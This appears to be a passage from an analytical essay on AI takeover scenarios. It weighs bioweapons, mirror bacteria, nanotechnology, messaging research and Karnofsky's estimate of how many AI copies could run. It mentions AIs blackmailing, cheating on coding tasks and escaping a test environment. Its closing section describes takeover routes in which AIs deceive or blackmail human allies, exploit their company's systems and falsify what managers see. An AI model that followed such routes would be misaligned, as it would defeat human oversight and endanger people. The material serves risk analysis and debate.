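Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, searched Ord's chapter for the argument behind the higher number and found very little. Ord describes risky research, laboratory accidents, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of cheap biotechnology. Thorstad says sceptics accept all of these facts and still don't expect the end of civilisation. In 2014 the US government commissioned a thousand-page study of the risks of such research. The study modelled a death toll of at most 80 million, about 1% of humanity, and did not mention existential risk.

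Thorstad also objects to Ord's selection of details. Ord says that the Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories. Thorstad quotes a leading expert's judgement, which Ord leaves out, that after 20 years the programme had produced nothing that would change the outcome of a battle. Ord ends by asking what will happen when the number of people able to start a pandemic grows large enough to include a murderous cult, and Thorstad replies that "questions are not arguments".

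One reader answered that Ord's estimate runs to 2100, so the state of amateur biology in 2023 is weak evidence about the risk in 2085. That is fair, but it makes the figure of 1 in 30 as hard to support as it is to refute. Thorstad shows that Ord did not establish a high number, but does not show that the number is low. Ord's chapter is about states, terrorists and accidents, so a writer can't use its number to estimate how likely an AI is to use disease for a takeover.

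### Nielsen's cultist

The physicist Michael Nielsen set out the replies to the sceptics more fully than most. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) begins with a member of a doomsday cult who asks an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to design a devastating virus and help release it. Nielsen says the sketch isn't meant to convince anyone, and he uses it to work through the usual objections.

Nielsen argues that not every developer will train its AI to refuse, because some groups, including armed forces and some open-source developers, will always want a system that tells them the truth without restriction. Even a model with strong safeguards offers little protection once anyone can download it, because people can cheaply retrain it to drop its refusals. He thinks the imbalance between unrestricted and safe systems is permanent, because "understand reality" is a clear goal for a developer,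 while people have to keep negotiating what a safe system should withhold.

A sceptic might also doubt that the virus could exist, and Nielsen admits that nobody knows. He argues that viruses with each of the dangerous properties are known, and that scientists are getting better at combining properties. This is the weakest step in the sequence, since the argument from trade-offs is that the properties don't combine well. Nielsen adds that a death rate of 50% or 90% would be little reassurance, because failing infrastructure and war would kill many of the survivors. That is probably true, but it defends a smaller claim than extinction. He acknowledges this early on, saying that he uses "existential risk" as shorthand for catastrophes that might kill "only" hundreds of millions.

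Other sceptics ask what an AI adds if the information is already in the scientific literature. Nielsen replies that combining scattered knowledge is much of what an outstanding scientist does. He argues that people can relax if they expect AI to remain mediocre, but have to rely on its safeguards if they expect it to resemble a team of brilliant advisers. He is surely right that predicting superintelligence is inconsistent with counting on AI to be incompetent.

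The cultist's motive is easier to dispute. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited more than 10,000 people, tried to develop chemical and biological weapons, and carried out deadly attacks in the 1990s. Ord uses the same example, but Thorstad denies that the cult ever sought to destroy humanity. Nielsen's account partly supports Thorstad. Aum's members expected to survive the apocalypse as an elect, which would be a good reason to avoid a weapon that would kill everyone.

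The "best skeptical response," according to Nielsen, is that institutions will cope. On this argument, governments can control laboratory equipment, suppliers can screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, the police can watch suspicious groups, and other AI systems can help. Nielsen agrees that this will work well in the short term, but he worries that a sudden jump in ability could leave institutions behind. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

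Nielsen deliberately made the villain a human cultist. He believes that many people dismiss the whole danger because they find it implausible that an AI would turn on its makers. With a cultist as the villain, nobody has to explain why the AI wants anything. But the AI does exactly what its user asks, so the story isn't about AI takeover.

### Would the defences stand still?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tests whether institutions would cope in a particular takeover story. He accepts for the sake of argument that a misaligned superintelligence arrives on the scenario's schedule. But he objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly change, even though, in the scenario, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories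 by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can surely put sensors and air filters in people's buildings.

Buterin gives a rough calculation to illustrate what is possible even without the miraculous technology in AI 2027. If cleaner air cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant testing and quarantine by 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by 1.5, together they would cut it by a factor of 18. For a disease in which each case would otherwise infect 15 other people, each case would then infect about 0.8, and an outbreak dies out when that number is below one. The multiplication assumes that nearly everybody has all three protections and that their effects don't overlap, so the real reduction would probably be smaller.

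He writes that a war with biological weapons would still be "extremely dangerous", and his argument doesn't cover some of the more exotic weapons. He also assumes that the AI hasn't hacked every defence, taken control of every local security force or persuaded people not to protect themselves. But he thinks imperfect defences could help. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it from attacking.

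Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, conceded part of this in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He wrote that real events will probably be "a lot less... clean" than the scenario, and that its writers had been under pressure to keep it simple and short. He also agreed that a friendly AI with enough time could block any particular attack, including a biological one, but he expected no such AI to exist. In the scenario, every leading system is misaligned, and any friendly one is months behind.

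Another commenter, Abram Demski, made the same point about the defences. In AI 2027, people would have to get their filters, tests and vaccines from the AIs that were planning to overthrow them, and those AIs could supply poor ones or none. Tom Davidson was more hopeful, because an AI that kept failing to find ideas that human experts had found would look suspicious, and its makers might catch it. He also thought that a six-month lag might not matter much if both the takeover and the defences took years to build.

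Buterin and Kokotajlo both think that good defences against disease are possible. They disagree mainly about whether anyone trustworthy will be in a position to build them. Buterin's argument is strong if several companies have AIs of similar strength and at least one is on humanity's side, but weak if all the best systems are misaligned and cooperating. In that second case, replacing the disease with some other weapon would change little.

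### The warning about mirror bacteria

The weapons that Buterin set aside included *mirror life*. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth overwhelmingly uses only one. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one. The fear is that immune systems, which recognise molecules largely by their shape, might fail to detect it, and that bacteria's natural enemies might be unable to attack it.

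In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, titled *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They could not rule out that the bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They argued that nobody should create such organisms unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe, and they thought the capability was at least a decade away. Most had started out sceptical of the danger, and some had spent years hoping to build mirror bacteria themselves.

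The idea came partly from outside the field. Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* traces part of it to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on risks from AI. Someone in its biosecurity group suggested looking into mirror life, and in 2019 the foundation began to fund the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who later co-wrote the warning. The signatories included two Nobel laureates and people who were giving up their own research goal, which made it hard to dismiss the warning as worry paid for by people who were already worried.

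Funders' attitudes changed quickly. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to design and build mirror cells. After the warning, several American funders announced that they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror life, and a UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. In *Mirror Life*, published by Think Global Health, two people who helped write the warning say they know of no scientist who still aims to create mirror life.

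Official bodies have been more cautious. Britain's chief scientific adviser held a meeting of experts in January 2025, and the Government Office for Science published the notes in *Mirror life* (2025). The participants thought that mirror organisms were probably decades away, if they were possible at all. They also pointed out that the same chemistry that might hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system might stop it from causing disease, and that nobody knows which effect would dominate. The notes are not government policy. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. Four months later Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, observed that governments had still not set out a policy response.

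Mirror bacteria are as exotic a mechanism as Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria, but scientific institutions studied the first and mostly ignored the second. Chemistry explains part of the difference, since laboratories already make large mirror-image molecules and mirror bacteria would be mirror-image versions of ordinary bacteria. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria also published a technical report of about 300 pages that other specialists could check, made a specific request that funders could act on, and didn't tie the organism to a story about AI.

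### Policies about people

Most official concern about AI and disease is about *misuse*, in which a person with bad intentions uses an AI system as an assistant. AI companies' safety policies set thresholds for this risk, which are levels of ability at which the companies promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a "High" threshold for models that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than its earlier models because it could no longer rule out that the model could help someone with a basic technical education make biological weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so.

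The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also warned that AI could open new ways for malicious people to make harmful pathogens. It proposed that federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Phillips complained a year later that such screening was still voluntary in Britain. In RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) went further than the companies and argued that existing models could already guide a motivated user. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) reported on exercises about how a government might respond to such a threat. The proposals included better disease surveillance and early warning.

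These measures bear only indirectly on a takeover story. Companies test for misuse by measuring how much a model adds to what a novice could do alone. The novice has hands, a bank account and perhaps access to a laboratory but lacks knowledge, while a misaligned superintelligence would have the knowledge but lack the rest. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does nothing to stop a model acting on its own plan. OpenAI's higher "Critical" threshold is more relevant because it includes a model that could carry out the whole process without human intervention, but it describes only what the model can do, not whether it would choose to do it. Screening and surveillance apply more generally. A DNA supplier that checks its orders hinders both a cultist and an AI posing as a customer.

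Human and AI motives also differ. The two writers in Think Global Health find it hard to imagine why anyone would use mirror bacteria as a weapon, because the harm would be so indiscriminate, though they worry about extremists. An AI that no longer depended on living things would not share that reason for restraint. We can therefore learn little about a misaligned AI from evidence that few people want to end the world. Evidence that some cultists do want this is also a poor guide to whether AIs will be misaligned.

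Official concern has made the engineered pathogen a more mundane choice of weapon for a fictional AI. In 2026, companies test for this danger and governments plan against it, so few readers will call it science fiction. But companies and governments have mostly prepared for a disaster with survivors who can distribute vaccines. Whether a disease could kill everyone remains unsettled. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review from 2025, counts engineered biology among the new threats to civilisation, but concludes only that human extinction "cannot be ruled out".

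## Why one strange detail can discredit a whole argument

The materials specialist who wrote *For FAI* in 2013 already believed that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the Earth. But an argument that jumped from a clever AI to "cracks protein folding" without explaining the physics in between set off "every crackpot alarm I have".

The author was alarmed mostly by the writers, and did not call nanotechnology impossible. The author objected that people who propose things physics may not allow, without explaining any of the difficulties, put themselves among the "people on the internet who have their own ideas about physics". Most scientists have met such people and have learned to stop reading early. One of the author's first conversations on LessWrong was with somebody who had their own view of quantum mechanics.

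This made the author nervous about showing the literature to colleagues. By luck, the author had first read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, and built up some goodwill. Without it, the step from smart computer to nanobots would have looked like soft science fiction, and the author would hardly have pursued the subject. The author also suspected that the movement most needed to attract physicists and others who are uncomfortable when an explanation turns into magic.

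The post says "maybe it's just me", but others had similar reactions. A commenter agreed that nanotechnology was needlessly science-fictional, and Émile Torres, a well-known critic of effective altruism, later cited "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss the risk from AI. The physicist who investigated those bacteria in 2023 was more careful, telling readers that the investigation covered one proposed weapon and did not debunk AI risk as a whole.

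### What a failed route takes away

Let T be the event that AI takes over by some means, and N the event that it takes over by nanotechnology. Every case of N is also a case of T, so P(N) ≤ P(T). No specific route to takeover can be more probable than takeover itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of AI takeover is 0.10. Routes that use nanotechnology account for 0.01, and all other routes account for 0.09. A physicist then proves that the nanomachines cannot work. The probability is now at least 0.09, and perhaps slightly higher, because an AI that would have used nanomachines might succeed another way. But a reader who thought the whole argument depended on nanotechnology would lower the probability to zero, a drop of 0.10 when the proof justifies a drop of at most 0.01.

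This mistake is easy to make. Someone who has read about only one route doesn't know which routes account for the other 0.09, and the writer who left them out is partly to blame.

How much a refuted detail weakens an argument also depends on what the writer claimed. The claim that everyone on Earth will die within the same second depends almost entirely on nanomachines, so a proof that they can't work would come close to refuting it. The same proof would barely weaken the claim that AI systems will somehow end up in control. Readers often find both claims in one essay and may not notice which one an objection weakens.

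### Details that make a story more believable

Readers often find detailed stories easier to believe, even though extra details can only lower a story's probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. She was 31, single and outspoken, had studied philosophy, and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

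This error is the *conjunction fallacy*. Perhaps some students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, which would have made their answer reasonable. To check, Tversky and Kahneman asked 119 other people to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the longer one higher. But when the researchers removed the description and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost nobody made the error. The extra detail was persuasive because it fitted the description.

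Their forecasting experiments are closer to takeover stories. In April 1982 they asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Half judged a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half judged an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

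Professionals made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, one group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. A second group put the chance of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47%. Most of the 115 participants worked as analysts, and many used scenarios in their jobs. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could notice the contradiction.

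Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well the cause would explain the effect, and use that impression in place of the probability that both will happen. An invasion of Poland, for example, would readily explain a diplomatic break. In another test, 58% of respondents thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's heart attack with a second, unrelated man's age, only 29% made the corresponding error.

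They found that adding a motive or cause tends to make an event seem more likely if the addition explains the event reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind unprompted. Details that clash have the opposite effect. Respondents judged it improbable that a man named Bill "is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby", though they found it quite believable that he was bored by music.

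Nanotechnology explains how everyone could die at once, and few readers would have thought of it themselves. Whether it seems fairly likely in itself depends on the reader. Someone with no opinion about chemistry may accept the machines and think takeover more probable as a result. A materials specialist can't accept them so easily, because they clash with what he or she knows. If this application of the findings is right, the same paragraph could persuade a general audience but lose specialists, and a writer who tested it only on the general audience wouldn't discover the problem.

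Yudkowsky retold the Polish experiment in a post called *Conjunction Fallacy*, and ended it by inviting readers to count the details that their favourite futurist adds to predictions. *For FAI* makes the same criticism of the literature on friendly AI.

### Would a list of routes work better?

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something is feasible, but distrusted them as the main way of estimating a probability. One reason was that people overrate an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps and underrate one that could come about in many unlikely ways. AI takeover could come about in many ways, so a single well-told story may persuade people more than an honest list of possible routes, even if the list describes a larger danger.

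However, *unpacking* a description of an event, by naming some of the cases it covers, generally makes the event seem more likely. Death from "traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" tends to seem likelier than death from an accident, though both descriptions cover the same deaths. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. The effect appears in people with relevant experience as well as in students. In an experiment published in 2012, 32 men with experience of planning searches estimated the chance that a missing person had left the search area. Those who first considered five ways this could have happened gave higher estimates.

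On this evidence, an author should name hacking, bribery, blackmail and a few more, but later experiments suggest choosing the examples carefully. In 2004, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that naming typical cases made no difference to people's probability estimates, while naming unusual ones lowered them. Students in a related experiment thought death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than death from a natural cause. One explanation is that the examples narrow what people think about, so after reading about asthma and flu they forget about heart disease.

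In the six studies of *Unpacking Unpacking* (2011), Redden and Frederick found that extra detail can make an event seem less likely, especially when people would have thought of the details anyway. A longer description is harder to take in, and people seem to treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable.

These findings conflict, and none of them concerns AI. If the result about unusual cases carries over, the worst wording would be "by nanotechnology or some other means", because the strange example would lead readers to imagine fewer other means. It would be better to begin with theft and bribery. But it isn't obvious which cases of AI takeover readers consider typical. Someone who has seen the *Terminator* films may consider an army of robots typical.

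Vividness also has mixed results. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), personalised simulations of two long-term risks, one to do with science funding and one with satellites, made both risks feel close. An AI system supplied the structure and physical detail of each simulation, and participants supplied the feelings and first-person point of view. The simulations' effect on attitudes was less reliable, perhaps partly because of existing opinions. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years, and ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in attitudes to it. Readers who have already made up their minds about AI may likewise find a takeover story gripping without changing their opinion.

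### "It was only one example"

When an expert attacks the nanotechnology, a defender can answer that it was only one example. The arithmetic supports this defence if the writer offered it as an illustration or a lower bound, but critics have two good replies.

The first reason is about the writer's judgement. Yudkowsky described a nanotechnology route in 2008 and still used one in 2022. In the discussion of the 2023 investigation, a critic imagined a passenger who insists ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an engineer inspects the boilers and finds nothing wrong, the passenger says the ship will sink anyway, on a sandbar. The passenger could still be right, but the other passengers should believe the warning a little less.

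A defender replied that the comparison misrepresents the theory. The original fear was of a saboteur, and the boilers came up only because people kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship. Another participant agreed but still thought the failure should count against the theory. If the ten clearest ways to sink the ship all proved impossible, everyone would feel safer, so ruling out even one should reassure them somewhat.

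A mistake about one detail may lower a reader's estimate of takeover considerably, because it is also evidence about the writer's judgment. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the writer is a good judge of technology, in which case the probability of takeover is 15%, and a 40% chance that the writer is a poor one, in which case it is 2.5%. The overall probability is then 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 2.5% = 10%. Now suppose the writer's favourite route to takeover proves impossible. If good judges make such a mistake one time in five, and poor judges three times in five, the chance that this writer is a good judge falls from 60% to one in three. The probability of takeover falls to about 6.7%, or to 6% after subtracting a tenth of that for the lost route.

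So a sensible reader can end up well below 0.09, though still far from zero. How far below depends on how much the reader was relying on the writer. A reader who has already worked through the other routes independently has little reason to care about one writer's choice of examples. But a newcomer has almost nothing except the writer to go on, so a sharp fall in confidence after one bad example is less foolish than the simple arithmetic makes it look.

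How much an example's failure weakens the case for other routes also depends on why the writer picked it. The failure casts more doubt on them if the example was meant to be the most probable route anyone could think of than if it was just quick or easy to picture. In Yudkowsky's plot, nanotechnology also has to replace human industry. A virus can't do that, so fewer examples could substitute for nanotechnology than the defence suggests. The defender can still propose other machinery for the job, such as altered algae or ordinary robots.

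### Can anyone refute a case with many routes?

The critics' second answer is that a writer who can always switch to another route can never lose the argument. One reader of the 2023 investigation asked: if physical difficulties don't count as evidence that a superintelligence is unable to do something, what could?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three published the essay through their company, Mechanize, whose critics tell them that its work will destroy the world. The essay addresses the theory that AIs trained by present methods will end up with alien goals, and doesn't discuss interchangeable routes to takeover. Barnett and colleagues object that the theory makes no testable predictions about today's systems, yet its defenders call every new observation compatible with it. If a chatbot is friendly,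 the defenders answer that its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, they say, but nobody should believe in one without specific evidence.

Critics can also extend the charge from motives to means. When a critic rebuts the nanomachines, the defender switches to a virus, and when the critic rebuts the virus, the defender switches to hacked factories, without ever having to concede anything.

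Part of the trouble is that nobody can disprove the claim "some route exists" by refuting examples, however many they refute. A general argument can disprove it, just as conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, including those that nobody has designed yet. To rule out takeover in the same way, a critic would need to find something that every route requires and show that AIs will not have it. Vermeer's study of extinction went some way towards this by listing what an AI would need whatever weapon it chose, such as the ability to keep operating without human workers. A defender who wants the case to be testable can also name the shared requirements and say what evidence would count against them.

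Another reply is that the problem affects both sides. Someone who expects AI to take over in twenty years and someone who expects it never to do so may both predict that the next nineteen years will be quiet, so those years cannot confirm the second view if they cannot refute the first. The sceptic can answer that extraordinary claims start with a low probability and need evidence to raise it, but then the two must argue about how low that probability should start, and observations of chatbots alone won't settle that.

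A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum also objected to the demand that only empirical evidence count. The objection is a little unfair, because Barnett and colleagues spend a good part of the essay on theory. They argue, for instance, that evolution is a poor analogy for training an AI because evolution can adjust only the genome, while training adjusts every connection in the network.

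An example in the same essay shows how little the available evidence settles. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by AI systems, including blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks, and say these look just like what a theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are distinctly human. Humans do blackmail and cheat, but an AI with alien goals might also find both useful. The list could test either theory only if someone had said beforehand which kinds of misbehaviour to expect and which would be a surprise.

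Offering several routes to takeover protects a writer from readers who would reject the whole argument because one route seems implausible, but it can also make readers suspect that no rebuttal will ever be enough. A writer can reduce this suspicion by openly conceding when a route fails and saying how much that weakens the argument.

### Tests of AI messages on the public

Since 2024, several groups have measured how people respond to messages about AI risk. None of their experiments compares exotic and mundane mechanisms by changing only the means of takeover in a message, but they do give some idea of how much effect any message can have.

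The largest test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five news headlines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

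The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which stayed higher throughout. So talk of extinction does not seem to put the average reader off, at least in small doses. The reaction in *For FAI* is still possible, because a few alarmed physicists could easily go unnoticed in an average over thousands of people.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a more casual poll from 2024. The researchers asked about 570 Americans for the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and then asked again. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the rest didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3%. When the page also listed counterarguments, three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it.

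The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people misusing dangerous tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about hostile new agents raised them less. This is the closest any of the polls comes to favouring the mundane, but it compares causes of disaster, not means of takeover. It also deserves little weight, because people rated a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, the third most compelling of the eleven.

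Advocates have run their own tests to find messages that move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each respondent saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, 15 times. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did somewhat better than those about existential risk, perhaps because the weapons are familiar, but the messages differed in too many other ways to tell.

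Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people engage poorly with dangers they can't connect to their own lives, and give death by nanomachine swarms as an example of a danger without precedent in human experience. Their test compares themes, so it can't show that nanomachines do worse than, say, hacking. It also forces respondents to rank the messages, so a theme can finish last and still have some effect, as the extinction headlines did in Hoes and Gilardi's study.

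The mental health theme scored badly in the test largely because of one strange message, in which a user says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Each theme had only three messages, so one could lower the average a lot. Without this message, the theme's average score rose to zero, the middle of the scale.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that a precedent makes AI catastrophe much more believable. In July 2026 the firm played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal Americans. To make catastrophe believable, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups the firm replaced the warnings with a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test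 environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. It made dangers that the July groups had treated as conjecture seem real.

The incident involved hacking and deception, which are mundane mechanisms, but it had also actually happened, so we can't tell from the focus groups whether the mechanism or the precedent made the difference. The two rounds also used different participants and scripts that differed in other ways, and focus groups are small. In the August script, the speaker admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants responded by naming films, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to *The Terminator*, but the message still worked. Evidently, a resemblance to science fiction doesn't always discredit an argument if the speaker acknowledges it and has a real case to offer.

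Strange wording seems to matter less than one might fear. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested whether people's views changed after they read passages describing AI systems in more or less human terms. Participants answered questions before and after reading, such as whether humanity risks losing control. Any immediate effects were modest, though repeated exposure over years might have larger ones.

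Conversation may change people's views more than a headline does. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and matched the answers of 89 who responded both before and after. Their median estimate of the risk if AI companies continued largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. The jump looks large partly because respondents chose among seven ranges, and the median moved up by one. The mean rose by about 6 percentage points, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

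Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This is roughly what *For FAI* would have predicted, but the experts may have heard the arguments before, and only two of them lowered their estimates. There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers.

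The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers would give readers versions of one story that differ only in the weapon, which could be nanomachines, a virus or hacked factories. Readers would then estimate the chance of AI takeover by any means and rate the writer's judgement. Next, an expert would argue that the weapon would not work, and the researchers would see how far the estimates fell. Some of the readers should know chemistry, because *For FAI* raised concerns about readers who do.

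Until someone runs such a test, the most direct evidence is an anecdote. A participant in an online debate about Yudkowsky's examples had sometimes replaced the nanomachines with a pandemic and a drug that holds the disease off without curing it. In this version, the AI gives the drug to a small, docile workforce, which maintains its computers and builds it a new industrial base while everyone else dies. Fewer than ten people had heard the story, but they seemed to find it more convincing and less like science fiction. A defender of the nanotechnology example worried that such plots would make people think about how film heroes might beat the pandemic. The participant who told the pandemic story had also met that reaction, but found it easier to overcome than disbelief in nanotechnology.

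## Scenarios without superintelligence or new physics

Writers who worry that nanomachines will put readers off can use a pandemic instead. But the story still contains a mind that outthinks all of humanity, which some readers find just as hard to believe. Several writers have therefore tried to do without superintelligence too. Their AIs either have ordinary human skills and win a conflict through numbers, or never need to fight because people gradually hand over control.

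### How many copies?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that human-level AIs without bodies could defeat humanity because there could be so many of them. A developer trains a model once, adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, and this takes far more computing than running the finished model. A company that has just trained the first human-level AI therefore already has enough computers to run a great many copies of it.

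Karnofsky does the division in a footnote. Suppose that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing that went into training could then run a single copy for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years, enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky's figure is "several hundred million" copies. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

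Karnofsky adapted the two inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing values that suit human-level AI arriving fairly early, around 2036. Both inputs are very uncertain. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power to run, there would be a tenth as many copies. However, Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central estimates would give an even larger population.

Researchers can now do similar calculations for real hardware. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI's models were producing perhaps 19 trillion *tokens* a day, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. But on a set of software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 used between 100,000 and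 a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, OpenAI had the equivalent of only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These digital workers could do only the tasks that AI could already do in 2025.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) made a similar estimate for AI research in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They divided 10¹³ tokens a day by 500,000 tokens for each day of a researcher's work and got the equivalent of 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way would make it 2 million or 200 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computers to run about a million copies of an AI at 50 times human speed, though those copies would be superintelligent.

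So several hundred million is near the top of the range for one company's present hardware, and several million is a safer guess. Karnofsky's figure is for later and larger hardware. The LessWrong post *Counting AGIs* extends Epoch AI's projections of the largest possible training runs. The extended projections reach 10³⁰ operations in 2034, so that part of the footnote is still reasonable.

The cost of running a copy is harder to predict. Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems. But developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if this takes a hundred times as much computation per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks at once. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would become 3 million. The first human-level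 systems might also be slower than people and too expensive to use widely, which would give researchers time to study them.

José Luis Ricón (2022) raised a different objection in *Set Sail For Fail?*, on the blog Nintil. He argued that Karnofsky had accounted for arithmetic but not for memory. OpenAI's GPT-3 was reportedly trained on 1,024 chips, which can do enough arithmetic to run about 125,000 copies of it at once. But GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes of memory and each chip holds 32, so the chips have room for only about 90 copies. Even with the hundredfold improvement Ricón was willing to allow, the total would be far below several hundred million.

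Ricón's objection is weaker than it looks, because a company can load a model once and have it work on many conversations at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day in 2025. Memory matters more for long tasks, where chips spend much of their time moving data, so the objection probably lowers the number of AI workers a company could run, but not to a tiny number.

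### From a workforce to an army

A few million skilled workers couldn't defeat eight billion people through work alone, but in Karnofsky's scenario the AI copies are only the starting population. They write software, trade on financial markets and invent things, and their owners spend the profits on more computers. They also research how to run more copies on the same chips. Businesses use them throughout the economy, perhaps to operate robots and military drones. Nearly all of them behave well meanwhile. Karnofsky compares them to a population on the brink of revolution, which mostly avoids doomed attacks until it sees a real chance of winning.

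The AIs' main weakness is that most of their servers would be in a few places, where people who understood the danger could shut them down or bomb them. The AIs therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they control the machines. They could get one by recruiting human allies through deception, blackmail or a sincere promise of good treatment after the takeover. An ally could rent servers and buy land, and would own the headquarters on paper. The AIs might instead exploit security holes in their own company's systems and falsify what its managers see, so that the servers appear to be making money.

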